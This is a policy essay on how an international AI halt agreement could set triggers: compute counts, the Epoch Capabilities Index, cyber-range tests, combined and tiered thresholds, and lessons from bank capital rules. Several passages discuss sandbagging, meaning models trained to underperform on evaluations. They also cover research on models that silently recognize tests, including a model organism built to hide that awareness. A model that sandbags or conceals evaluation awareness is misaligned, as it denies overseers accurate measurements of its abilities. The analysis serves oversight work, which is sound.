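A model that can tell when it is being evaluated can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Researchers usually look for this awareness by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, but these remarks are becoming an unreliable sign. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

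*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

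Donnelly and colleagues checked whether internal measurements could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The researchers could then use the symbol to check three families of detection methods, which were given no information about it. None consistently did better than chance, although the setting was fairly easy because the model relied on obvious cues to recognize tests.

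When the researchers told the model which family it belonged to, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on none from AgentHarm, which asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with tools. Long, realistic tasks may therefore be harder to recognize than exam questions, and using them could improve evaluations. The studies that Donnelly and colleagues review disagree about how strongly recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour, but a developer who wanted a low score could train the model to act on that recognition.

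### A composite score as the line

A treaty could spread its line over many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. Researchers estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so they can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

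The AI Futures Project suggests that governments use an index like this, with some private benchmarks, to check whether their limits on research compute are working. Its main advantage as a trigger is that it covers many benchmarks, so a model would have to underperform on most of them to lower its overall score much. If a model's capability is half a unit above a benchmark's difficulty and the slope is 4, the model should score 88%. The frontier has advanced by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, so to appear a year behind, the model would have to score 45% and do similarly badly on most other benchmarks. Anyone who had used it for real work would probably notice that these scores were too low.

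A single overall score also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but in software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. An overall threshold of 165 would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, which is probably more relevant to automating AI research. A separate threshold for each dangerous skill would avoid this problem, but each would depend on fewer tests and be easier to influence.

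A model's score can also change after its release. By November, Astra's score was 169, three points higher than in Lee's analysis. The record rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, so three points is about two months of progress. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Such revisions are normal for a research index, but under a treaty any of them could start or end a halt. The parties would have to fix the method and the list of benchmarks in advance, and agree on how to replace benchmarks that become too easy.

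The parties would argue about which benchmarks to include, because the list determines how much weight each one gets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its influence. The parties would also need a rule for uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would be similarly uncertain. Requiring 95% confidence before a halt would allow training to continue on many models that had probably crossed the threshold.

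According to Epoch AI, the index already includes private test questions from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Keeping questions private normally stops developers from training on the answers. Under a halt, it would stop them from preparing a model to fail particular questions. If a model did much worse on well-known public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, inspectors would have good reason to suspect such preparation. This comparison would miss a model that holds back on anything resembling a test, because it would do equally badly on both sets. Private questions also stop being useful once the developer reads them, which it can do whenever the test runs on its own servers.

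### The UK's cyber range result

In late 2026, an outside evaluator supported OpenAI's own finding that its models had reached a severe threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch.

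The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

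| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. They bear mainly on the second condition, a new attack on a defended target.

Several features of the test make that result harder to interpret. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one. No security team was watching, so the test did not show whether the models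 could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The result is a good basis for a trigger because a government or a thief with a copy of the model could remove the safeguards too, though it describes the public product poorly. The institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have succeeded with more time or better prompting.

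If a halt had depended on this test, OpenAI or the US government could reasonably have demanded a repeat because of the setup error. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test. A treaty would need to specify whether training stops during such a dispute, or a developer could gain months by contesting every flaw.

We can also learn little from this case about an unwilling developer. OpenAI had already reported the severe rating itself, and the rating led to tighter safeguards and more vetting of users rather than a halt, so OpenAI still launched the model. The institute confirmed what OpenAI had reported, which is much easier than overturning a developer's denial.

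### Late tests and missing tests

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before its launch, by which time it was too late to ban training the model. People who prefer compute limits often object to capability evaluations for this reason, since a developer can calculate a run's operations before starting it. An evaluation after training can still stop developers from training the next model, and the parties could agree to lock up or delete the one that exceeded the limit. But someone might already have copied or used the dangerous model.

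Testing checkpoints during training would help, and simple tests, at least, need not take many resources. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on several safety benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions, which cut the resources needed by 97% to 99%. Inspectors could use short tests like these to decide when to run long ones. The short tests would be useless if the developer had prepared the model for them, so inspectors would sometimes need to run the full test without warning.

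The line must also be lower than the level the parties consider dangerous:

trigger line = dangerous level − growth before the next test − later gains from post-training − measurement error

Suppose a model could gain two ECI points between tests and three more from post-training, and the measurement could be three points too low. The threshold would then have to be eight points below the dangerous level, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. These inputs are illustrative, but smaller margins look risky. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra is four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded every time on Zero Energy, where Sol failed every time. If the parties had tested only finished models, a margin of three points would have given them no warning.

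Tests with partial credit give earlier warning than tests a model can only pass or fail. Mythos Preview finished the 32-step test The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but completed an average of 22 steps. Unfinished models are harder to test because a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning may do badly at long tasks that it could manage after a little more training. To find out, inspectors would have to give a copy that training, which might create the model they were trying to prevent.

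A wide margin would also halt some harmless models. That may be acceptable if the parties worry more about missing a dangerous one, but developers of the harmless models could fairly complain, and a government under commercial pressure would hear that complaint often.

Tests during training cover only the dangerous skills their designers thought of, and even those are becoming harder to assess. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The institute's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. They also did original security research, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

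AI abilities tend to rise together, so a model with a composite score far above those of all earlier models probably has some skills that nobody has tested. The parties could treat a large jump in the score as a reason to stop and investigate. They should not halt automatically, because the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for detecting sudden accelerations raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The score would also miss a narrow danger, such as a specialized biology model with mediocre scores in mathematics and coding, so a low score is a much weaker reason to continue than a high score is to halt.

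### What an international evaluator would need

An evaluator needs access to every large model a developer has trained, including those it uses only internally, and to checkpoints from runs in progress. Developers must not choose which checkpoint to submit. The hashes Shavit proposed for checking training records could let inspectors confirm that the copy being tested came from the declared run.

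Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time and computing power for many attempts. A time limit alone can change the result. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have caused evaluators to record at least half of them as failures. Evaluators should also see the model's full reasoning and measure its internal activity, though neither would reliably show that it was performing at its full ability.

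Rival states would find much of this hard to accept. A government would have to give inspectors, some of them from the rival state, a model that can attack networks and has had its safeguards removed. The evaluator would have to keep its test questions secret, because they would be useless once the developer had read them. Some tests of dangerous abilities would also reveal what a state knows about weapons or about weaknesses in its rival's systems.

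The parties could run the tests on a small isolated cluster that both have inspected, like the one Shavit suggested for rerunning parts of a training run. The model and the private questions would go in, and only an agreed report would come out. Both sides would have to trust that the cluster erased everything afterwards, and a frontier model might need more chips than a small cluster has. The AI Security Institute's access to OpenAI's models is no precedent for this, since OpenAI cooperated and the UK and US governments are allies.

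A state that trains a model in an undeclared data center has no need to make it underperform, because nobody will test it.

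## Triggers that combine several indicators

Each indicator misses different things, so a treaty could use several together. An evader who defeats one would then still have to evade the others. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them.

An any-of trigger fires when at least one indicator crosses its threshold, and an all-of trigger fires only when every indicator does. A weighted trigger adds the indicators into one score, counting some more than others, and fires when the score crosses a threshold.

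### What each rule does to the cost of evasion

Let cᵢ be the least a developer must spend to keep indicator i under its line while still building the forbidden model. Under an all-of trigger, one indicator below its line is enough to prevent a halt, so the developer picks the cheapest:

all-of evasion cost = smallest cᵢ

Under an any-of trigger, the developer has to keep every indicator down. That includes the most expensive one, so the total can't be less than its cost. If the developer deals with each indicator separately and the efforts don't interfere, the total is at most the sum:

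largest cᵢ ≤ any-of evasion cost ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that relabelling training to lower the operation count costs $5 million, making the model underperform on tests costs $20 million, and obtaining enough unregistered chips costs $300 million. A developer can escape an all-of trigger for $5 million, because defeating one indicator is enough. Escaping an any-of trigger requires defeating all three, which costs between $300 million and $325 million. It costs $300 million if the unregistered chips are in a hidden site, because inspectors then have no operations to count and no model to test.

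When evading one indicator makes another harder to evade, evading both takes more effort than the sum of evading each alone. For example, splitting a cluster to avoid a size limit usually takes extra chips, which makes it harder to stay under a limit on total chips.

A weighted trigger lets the developer choose which indicators to reduce. Suppose the operation count is at 150% of its line, the capability score and the chip count are both at 120%, and the trigger fires when the average exceeds 100%. To keep it from firing, the developer has to remove 90 percentage points in total. Relabelling takes the first 50 points off the operation count for $5 million, or $100,000 a point, compared with $1 million a point for the capability score and $15 million for the chip count. If the price per point stays the same, the developer can remove all 90 by relabelling, for $9 million. The operation count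 then falls to 60% of its line, and the other two indicators stay 20% above theirs.

Drafters can limit this by giving no credit for lowering an indicator below a set floor. With a floor of 80%, relabelling can remove only 70 points, and the developer has to remove the other 20 by lowering the capability score, which raises the total cost to $27 million. If the floor is the line itself, the developer has to bring all three indicators down to their lines, which makes the weighted trigger an any-of trigger.

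### The price of false alarms

An any-of trigger is harder to escape, but it also fires more often by mistake. If each of three indicators wrongly flags 5% of harmless training runs, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given run is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

A treaty could also require a halt when any two of the three indicators cross their thresholds. An evader would then have to keep two indicators below their thresholds, and would choose the two that are easiest to suppress.

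| Rule | Evasion cost in the example | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three indicators | $5 million | 0.01% |
| Any two of the three | $20–25 million | 0.7% |
| Chip register alone | $300 million | 5% |
| Any one of the three | $300–325 million | 14% |

On these numbers, an any-of trigger doesn't seem worth the extra false alarms. The chip register alone makes evasion cost $300 million. Adding the two weaker indicators raises that by at most $25 million and nearly triples the false alarms.

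The argument for an any-of trigger is that drafters are unlikely to know in advance how much each indicator would cost to evade, and the cost differs between evaders. Suppose a company would pay $300 million to evade indicator A and $5 million to evade indicator B, while for a state the costs are reversed. If the treaty uses only one indicator, one of the two can evade it for $5 million. If the treaty uses both in an any-of trigger, each evader must evade both and pay at least $300 million.

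With 20 harmless runs a year, an any-of trigger with a 14% error rate has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 64% for a single indicator. If the trigger also caught one dangerous run that year, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. Keeping the combined error rate at 5% per run would require an error rate of only 1.7% for each indicator.

A false alarm could stop training in several countries at once under an international halt, whereas under a reporting law it only creates some unnecessary paperwork. If training stopped on a million H100s for a month and the owners had no other use for them, the lost chip time would be worth about $2.2 billion at $3 per chip-hour. The political damage could be worse, because each government would have had to trust that its rivals had also stopped, all over a danger that didn't exist. After two or three such mistakes, governments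 would probably raise the thresholds or leave the agreement.

Someone might also set off the trigger on purpose. A country whose developers are ahead could gain from a halt that preserves their lead, and a trigger that fires when any one indicator crosses its threshold gives that country more ways to cause a halt.

Requiring a second, independent check to confirm an alarm before halting training reduces mistaken halts but can make evasion easier. If the check wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, mistaken halts fall from 14% to 0.7% of harmless runs. But an evader can then avoid a halt by defeating only the confirmation. If the treaty parties used the capability test for this check, the cost of evasion in the example would drop from at least $300 million to $20 million. It would be safer to halt the run after an alarm unless the developer can show that it is harmless, though this would put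 the burden of proof on honest developers too.

### Shared points of failure

The 14% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which they may not be. If inspectors use the same faulty register to count chips and to estimate operations, both indicators will be wrong about the same runs. The combined rate is 5% if mistakes always coincide and 15% if they never do.

Overlap reduces false alarms, but the same overlap makes evasion easier. This table shows how some of the main evasions affect five indicators:

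| Evasion | Operation count | Chip register | Power survey | Compute cost | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site with unregistered chips | Defeated | Defeated | Weakened | Defeated | Defeated |
| Recording training as other work | Defeated | Unaffected | Unaffected | Defeated | Unaffected |
| Many small sites with registered chips | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weakened | Unaffected | Unaffected |
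| Better training algorithms | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Unaffected |
| Training a model to underperform | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weakened |

Operation counts and compute cost work poorly together because a developer can lower both by relabelling chip-hours. A capability test complements either of them much better, since relabelling and efficient algorithms don't change its result.

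A hidden site is the most serious way for several indicators to fail together. Lifland argues that developers could get around essentially any restriction on the inputs to AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Suppose each of three indicators catches 70% of violators. If they fail independently, a violator escapes all three 2.7% of the time. But if one violator in five has a hidden site that defeats all three, the escape rate is 22%. Adding three more indicators with the same weakness would reduce it to just over 20%. Adding instead a separate source with a 50% chance of exposing any violator, such as staff testimony, would halve the rate from 22% to 11%.

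Parties should therefore choose indicators that fail for different reasons. Manufacturers' chip records, power readings taken at the site and testimony from staff come from different people and equipment, so falsifying one does little to falsify the others. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification on this principle, and argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built.

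Some of the layers' weaknesses overlap, however. Network taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, both depend on small trusted clusters to analyse the data, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both. A state can weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews by keeping its project small and choosing staff who are loyal and good at lying. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and device-based layers to be open to circumvention until developers have made substantial progress on them, so a treaty might have fewer than six effective layers in the near term.

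The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also rely more on tracking chips than on getting information from people. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, five include protections for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence and interviews. The researchers divide enforcement into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, finding hidden ones, and preventing violations at monitored sites. A violator needs only one of these to fail, so adding more ways to monitor declared data centers would not make up for having no way to find undeclared ones.

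### Laws that join operations to revenue

The strictest duties in California's and New York's AI laws apply only to developers that exceed the thresholds for both computing operations and revenue.

There is a reasonable argument for making a disclosure law apply only to companies that meet every threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a company's size could cover large, established businesses in other industries that are merely exploring AI. Adding an operations threshold excludes those businesses, and adding a revenue threshold spares small developers. This design suits legislators who worry more about burdening harmless companies than about missing a dangerous one, but for a halt agreement, missing a dangerous company matters more.

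A sequence of steps can also act as an all-of trigger. The California report and *Beyond Training* (2026), like Heim and Koessler, treat training compute as an initial filter. But if only models above the compute threshold are tested for capability, a halt requires a model to exceed both the compute and capability thresholds. A model efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold is not tested, however capable it is.

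The filter may miss more models as developers rely more on inference, the computation a model does when answering. *Beyond Training* reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids the problem by defining frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A treaty could keep the compute filter but also require testing of some models below it, chosen at random or because they show signs of unusual ability. Developers could then no longer avoid testing just by keeping the operation count low.

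### Capability scores that adjust a compute rule

A trigger can also combine indicators without setting a threshold for each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute as the main trigger for a pause and broad capability evaluations to recalibrate it. It rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they may not cover unknown ways a model could fail.

The AI Futures Project applied a similar idea to research compute in August 2026. It suggested that US companies use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. If the two minimums don't overlap, they leave at most 5% for everything else, including unpublished work on capabilities. The government would measure how capable the companies' models are, including models used only internally, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too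 slow.

Small adjustments to the minimums could have large effects. Raising the customer minimum from 70% to 73% would cut the remaining share from 5% to 2%. Under Tadepalli's model of software progress, that would slow progress by about a third if labour stayed the same. If the minimums added up to 100%, the rule would amount to a full halt.

A company that secretly moved compute from customers to research would build better models, which would raise its test scores. To keep the full advantage, it would have to both falsify its compute records and make its models underperform on the tests, as it would under an any-of trigger. If it only made its models underperform, it would avoid the next tightening, but the existing minimums would still apply.

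Mistakes would also do less harm than under an automatic halt. A wrongly high score would make the allocation stricter for a while, and the government could correct it after the next round of tests.

However, the score doesn't show why progress sped up. The cause might be secret research, better algorithms, or AI systems doing more of the work. A stricter minimum for every company would slow honest companies too, and it would do nothing about compute that auditors had not found. The government could also respond only after someone had trained and tested a stronger model. The scores are therefore better suited to correcting a compute rule that auditors already enforce than to making up for weak auditing.

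The AI Futures Project would ideally move to a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors judging, for instance, whether a company's work carries less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would be a weighted trigger whose weights depend on the assessors' judgment. Developers would have more trouble finding the easiest way to lower their score, but they could pressure the assessors. The project considers this option less robust against government malice or incompetence, because assessing risk is subjective.

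### Evidence from bank capital rules

Banks have faced combined triggers for years, and economists have measured how banks respond. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, which is mostly the owners' money and absorbs losses before depositors are affected. One rule bases the requirement on how risky the assets are. Large banks are allowed to estimate much of that risk with their own models, so they can influence the result, as a developer can influence a capability test. The other rule, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets, whatever their risk. Like an operation count, it is crude but leaves fewer judgments to dispute.

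A bank has to satisfy both rules, so together they work as an any-of trigger. Casellina, Castrén and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Basel III*, give formulas that combine into:

required capital ≥ the larger of L and R × μ × φ

Here L is the leverage requirement, R is the risk-weighted requirement, μ is the average risk weight of the risky assets, and φ is their share of all assets. With the paper's indicative values of 3% for L, 12% for R and 0.5 for μ, a bank with 80% risky assets needs capital equal to 4.8% of its assets. If its models understated the average risk weight as 0.2, the risk-weighted requirement alone would demand only 1.9%. The leverage requirement keeps the minimum at 3%, so the understatement reduces the bank's required capital by 1.8 percentage points instead of 2.9.

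Banks seem to understate risk when doing so benefits them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loans after a 2007 reform let banks use their own models to set capital requirements. Because regulators approved the models gradually, different banks' loans to the same firm could fall under different rules in the same year. Banks reported a 22% to 29% lower chance that the firm would default on loans where that estimate determined how much capital they needed. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

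The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The interest rate was a second indicator, and a bank could not lower it without losing income. The closest equivalent for AI may be a model's record of real work, which a developer could not reduce without giving up some of the model's value.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier*, tested whether combining ratios would have helped identify the banks that failed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They used 2006 data on 76 banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets, and flagged a bank if any of three ratios fell below its threshold. One of these was the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's dependable funding with its longer-term needs. For each share of failed banks they aimed to catch, they looked for the thresholds that produced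 the fewest false alarms.

The combination did no better than the leverage ratio alone when the target was below 80%. Above that, it produced fewer false alarms than any single ratio. It also allowed looser thresholds, as Buckmann and colleagues show for a target of 85%:

| Ratio | Minimum when used alone | Minimum in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
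| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

This qualifies the 14% calculation, in which each indicator's threshold stayed fixed as more indicators were added. Drafters who adopt an any-of trigger can loosen every threshold and still catch as many violators, because no single indicator has to catch them all. The bank researchers could choose their thresholds knowing which banks had failed. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so drafters would have to calibrate against weaker evidence, such as which past models had reached a given level of ability.

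The risk-weighted ratio, the one measure regulated in most places before the financial crisis, was the worst predictor of bank failure. In North America, where regulators also limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did. This pattern fits Goodhart's law, though Buckmann and colleagues say that differences in risk between regions could also explain it. If Goodhart's law is the reason, an indicator's record before a treaty may overstate how well it will work afterwards.

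Adding a simple rule can also push risk elsewhere. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, examined how European banks responded after regulators announced a leverage ratio at the end of 2009. For a bank constrained by that ratio, a riskier asset requires no more capital than a safe one. Banks below the planned 3% minimum raised their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. In the researchers' simulations, however, the extra capital more than offset the added risk, and distress became less likely even if risk-taking rose by three times the estimate. The risk-weighted capital rule also limited the shift, because a bank that took on enough risk would be constrained by it again.

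A developer who reaches an operations limit has a similar reason to get more capability out of each operation. It is much less certain than in banking that the limit would still reduce the danger overall, because nobody has measured how much developers would increase capability this way. Adding a capability threshold would at least restrict how much they could gain.

Banks manipulate the simple ratio too, which they can do by temporarily adjusting their balance sheets around the reporting date. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that some banks' leverage ratios at the end of a quarter differed from the quarter's average by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and in one case by 0.9. Those are large differences when the minimum is 3%. A treaty should use averages or unannounced dates for chip counts and power readings, so that a developer can't move equipment or pause a run just before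 an inspection.

The crude measure does the most harm when it is also the stricter one. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) and other US regulators changed the largest banks' leverage rules to make them a backstop to risk-based rules and to avoid discouraging low-risk activities. Casellina and colleagues found that most of the 87 large European banks they studied were closer to the risk-weighted limit than to the leverage limit. The leverage limit is still useful when it is the looser of the two, and it matters most when a bank's risk estimates are wrong.

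A halt agreement could use an operations limit in the same way. If the limit were well above the run size at which models usually reach the capability line, it would rarely stop a harmless model, but it would still stop a very large run whose developer had prepared the model to fail every test. The limit would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

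## Tiered triggers and moving thresholds

A treaty can also use a tiered trigger, which sets several thresholds on a single indicator, each with a different consequence. A low threshold requires developers to report a training run or let inspectors monitor it, and a higher one requires them to stop. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an early version, with regulation above a "danger threshold" and a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether its development should pause.

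### How a lower line protects the upper one

Tiers help mainly because inspectors already have a record of any developer who nears the halt threshold. Suppose the monitoring threshold is 10²² FLOP and the halt threshold is 10²⁴. A run on 1,000 H100s at 35% utilization would reach the first in about eight hours and the second in 33 days, so inspectors could watch 99% of the permitted operations.

If the records for the first 20 days show 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the run continues at the same rate to day 45, the true total is about 1.4 × 10²⁴. A developer who reports 9.9 × 10²³ has to explain why the chips dropped to half their recorded speed on day 20. Without the lower tier, inspectors would see only the final total, and the developer could invent a consistent history for it.

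This works against a developer who decides to cheat late, but not against one who understates the chips' speed from the first day, because the early records then agree with the later ones. A developer who wants to avoid monitoring altogether could present a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as 200 separate runs, though inspectors could catch that by requiring each run's operation count to include its parent run's count. Tiers don't help against a run on undeclared chips.

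*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires a government to provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations before a run above 10²² FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can then request checkpoints, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

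### The lines in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Those four include *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Lower line | Halt line | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | 10²² FLOP: approval and monitoring | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
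| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP: license | 10²⁷ FLOP | License from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP: registration | 10²⁷ FLOP | Extra verification from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

Two entries are less settled than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but in Aguirre's example developers would only register the run in a government database. They also list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions the figure as an example of a ceiling that would bring higher scrutiny.

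The halt lines differ by a factor of 1,000, largely because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a long halt. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI estimates that a run at its halt line would cost around a million dollars. It set the line below the frontier partly because it expected algorithms to improve for one or two years before any agreement took effect. MIRI says it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP, its upper line, is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts, and that even secret research won't bring the requirement down to 10²² FLOP, its lower line.

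The limits on computing speed determine how many unmonitored clusters an evader would have to combine. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 35% utilization, a developer needs about 91,000 H100s, or roughly 90 clusters just below Aguirre's line or 900 just below the licensing line in *A Narrow Path*. An evader would have the least hardware to hide under the strictest proposal, because reaching its threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes only 91 H100s, or six clusters of 16, with chips worth about $3 million. The draft agreement forbids owners from linking such clusters, but inspectors would have to discover the link, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

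Aguirre's upper speed limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s, applies to running a model, so it covers some of the computation used to produce answers, which training limits miss. Aguirre also adds a middle tier based on legal liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI would be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence, unless they qualified for an exemption. One exemption would cover models that use at most a tenth of each cap. Developers would therefore face rising costs well before the ban, which makes the final step less abrupt.

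Other parts of Aguirre's scheme depend on judgment. Developers must register an AI system before training it if it will be strong in two of three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence), and must get a safety plan approved in advance if it will be strong in all three. But they have to predict those qualities before the model exists, and a developer who wants to avoid approval can predict that it will have little autonomy. The definition of autonomy makes this harder by including models that someone could easily make autonomous, though developers could still dispute what counts as "easily".

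### Compute first, tests second

Tiers can also use different indicators. Heim and Koessler favour using training compute only as a first filter. In a halt agreement, inspectors would test the model from any run that crossed the compute threshold, and training would stop if the model reached the capability threshold. They would not have to test thousands of small models.

The small models then go untested. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that some of them could have harmful abilities and that the filter may give evaluators too many harmless large models to test.

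As algorithms improve, dangerous models would take less compute to train, so more of them would fall below the filter and go untested. Suppose the filter is at 10²⁵ FLOP and a dangerous ability currently takes 5 × 10²⁵. If the requirement falls threefold a year, developers could build the ability below the filter after about 18 months. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so after a little over eight months. Inspectors couldn't detect the change from their own results, because they wouldn't have tested the models below the filter.

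Randomly testing models below the filter helps only if inspectors test enough of them. If three of 200 smaller models are dangerous and inspectors test 20, they have about a 27% chance of picking at least one dangerous model. Giving all 200 a short test and following up on the highest scores would probably work better with honest developers, but a dishonest developer could prepare a dangerous model to score low on the short test.

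A law with a compute threshold can still prohibit some models that fall below it. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's brief for national governments, proposes requiring a license for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and banning certain abilities at any scale, including the ability to improve other AI. A developer could not defend a model with a banned ability by pointing to its low operation count, but someone would still have to discover that the model had the ability.

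If training continues during the tests, a developer gains from every delay and dispute. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures to apply as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. For a halt, this would mean stopping training at the threshold and resuming only if the model passes the tests. Delay would then hurt the developer, who would have good reason to hand over the model and records quickly. But the developer would still want a low score, so stopping before testing does nothing to prevent sandbagging.

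### Presumption and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act deals with part of the filter problem by treating its compute threshold as a presumption. As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* explains, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that it does. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it makes the case for doing so.

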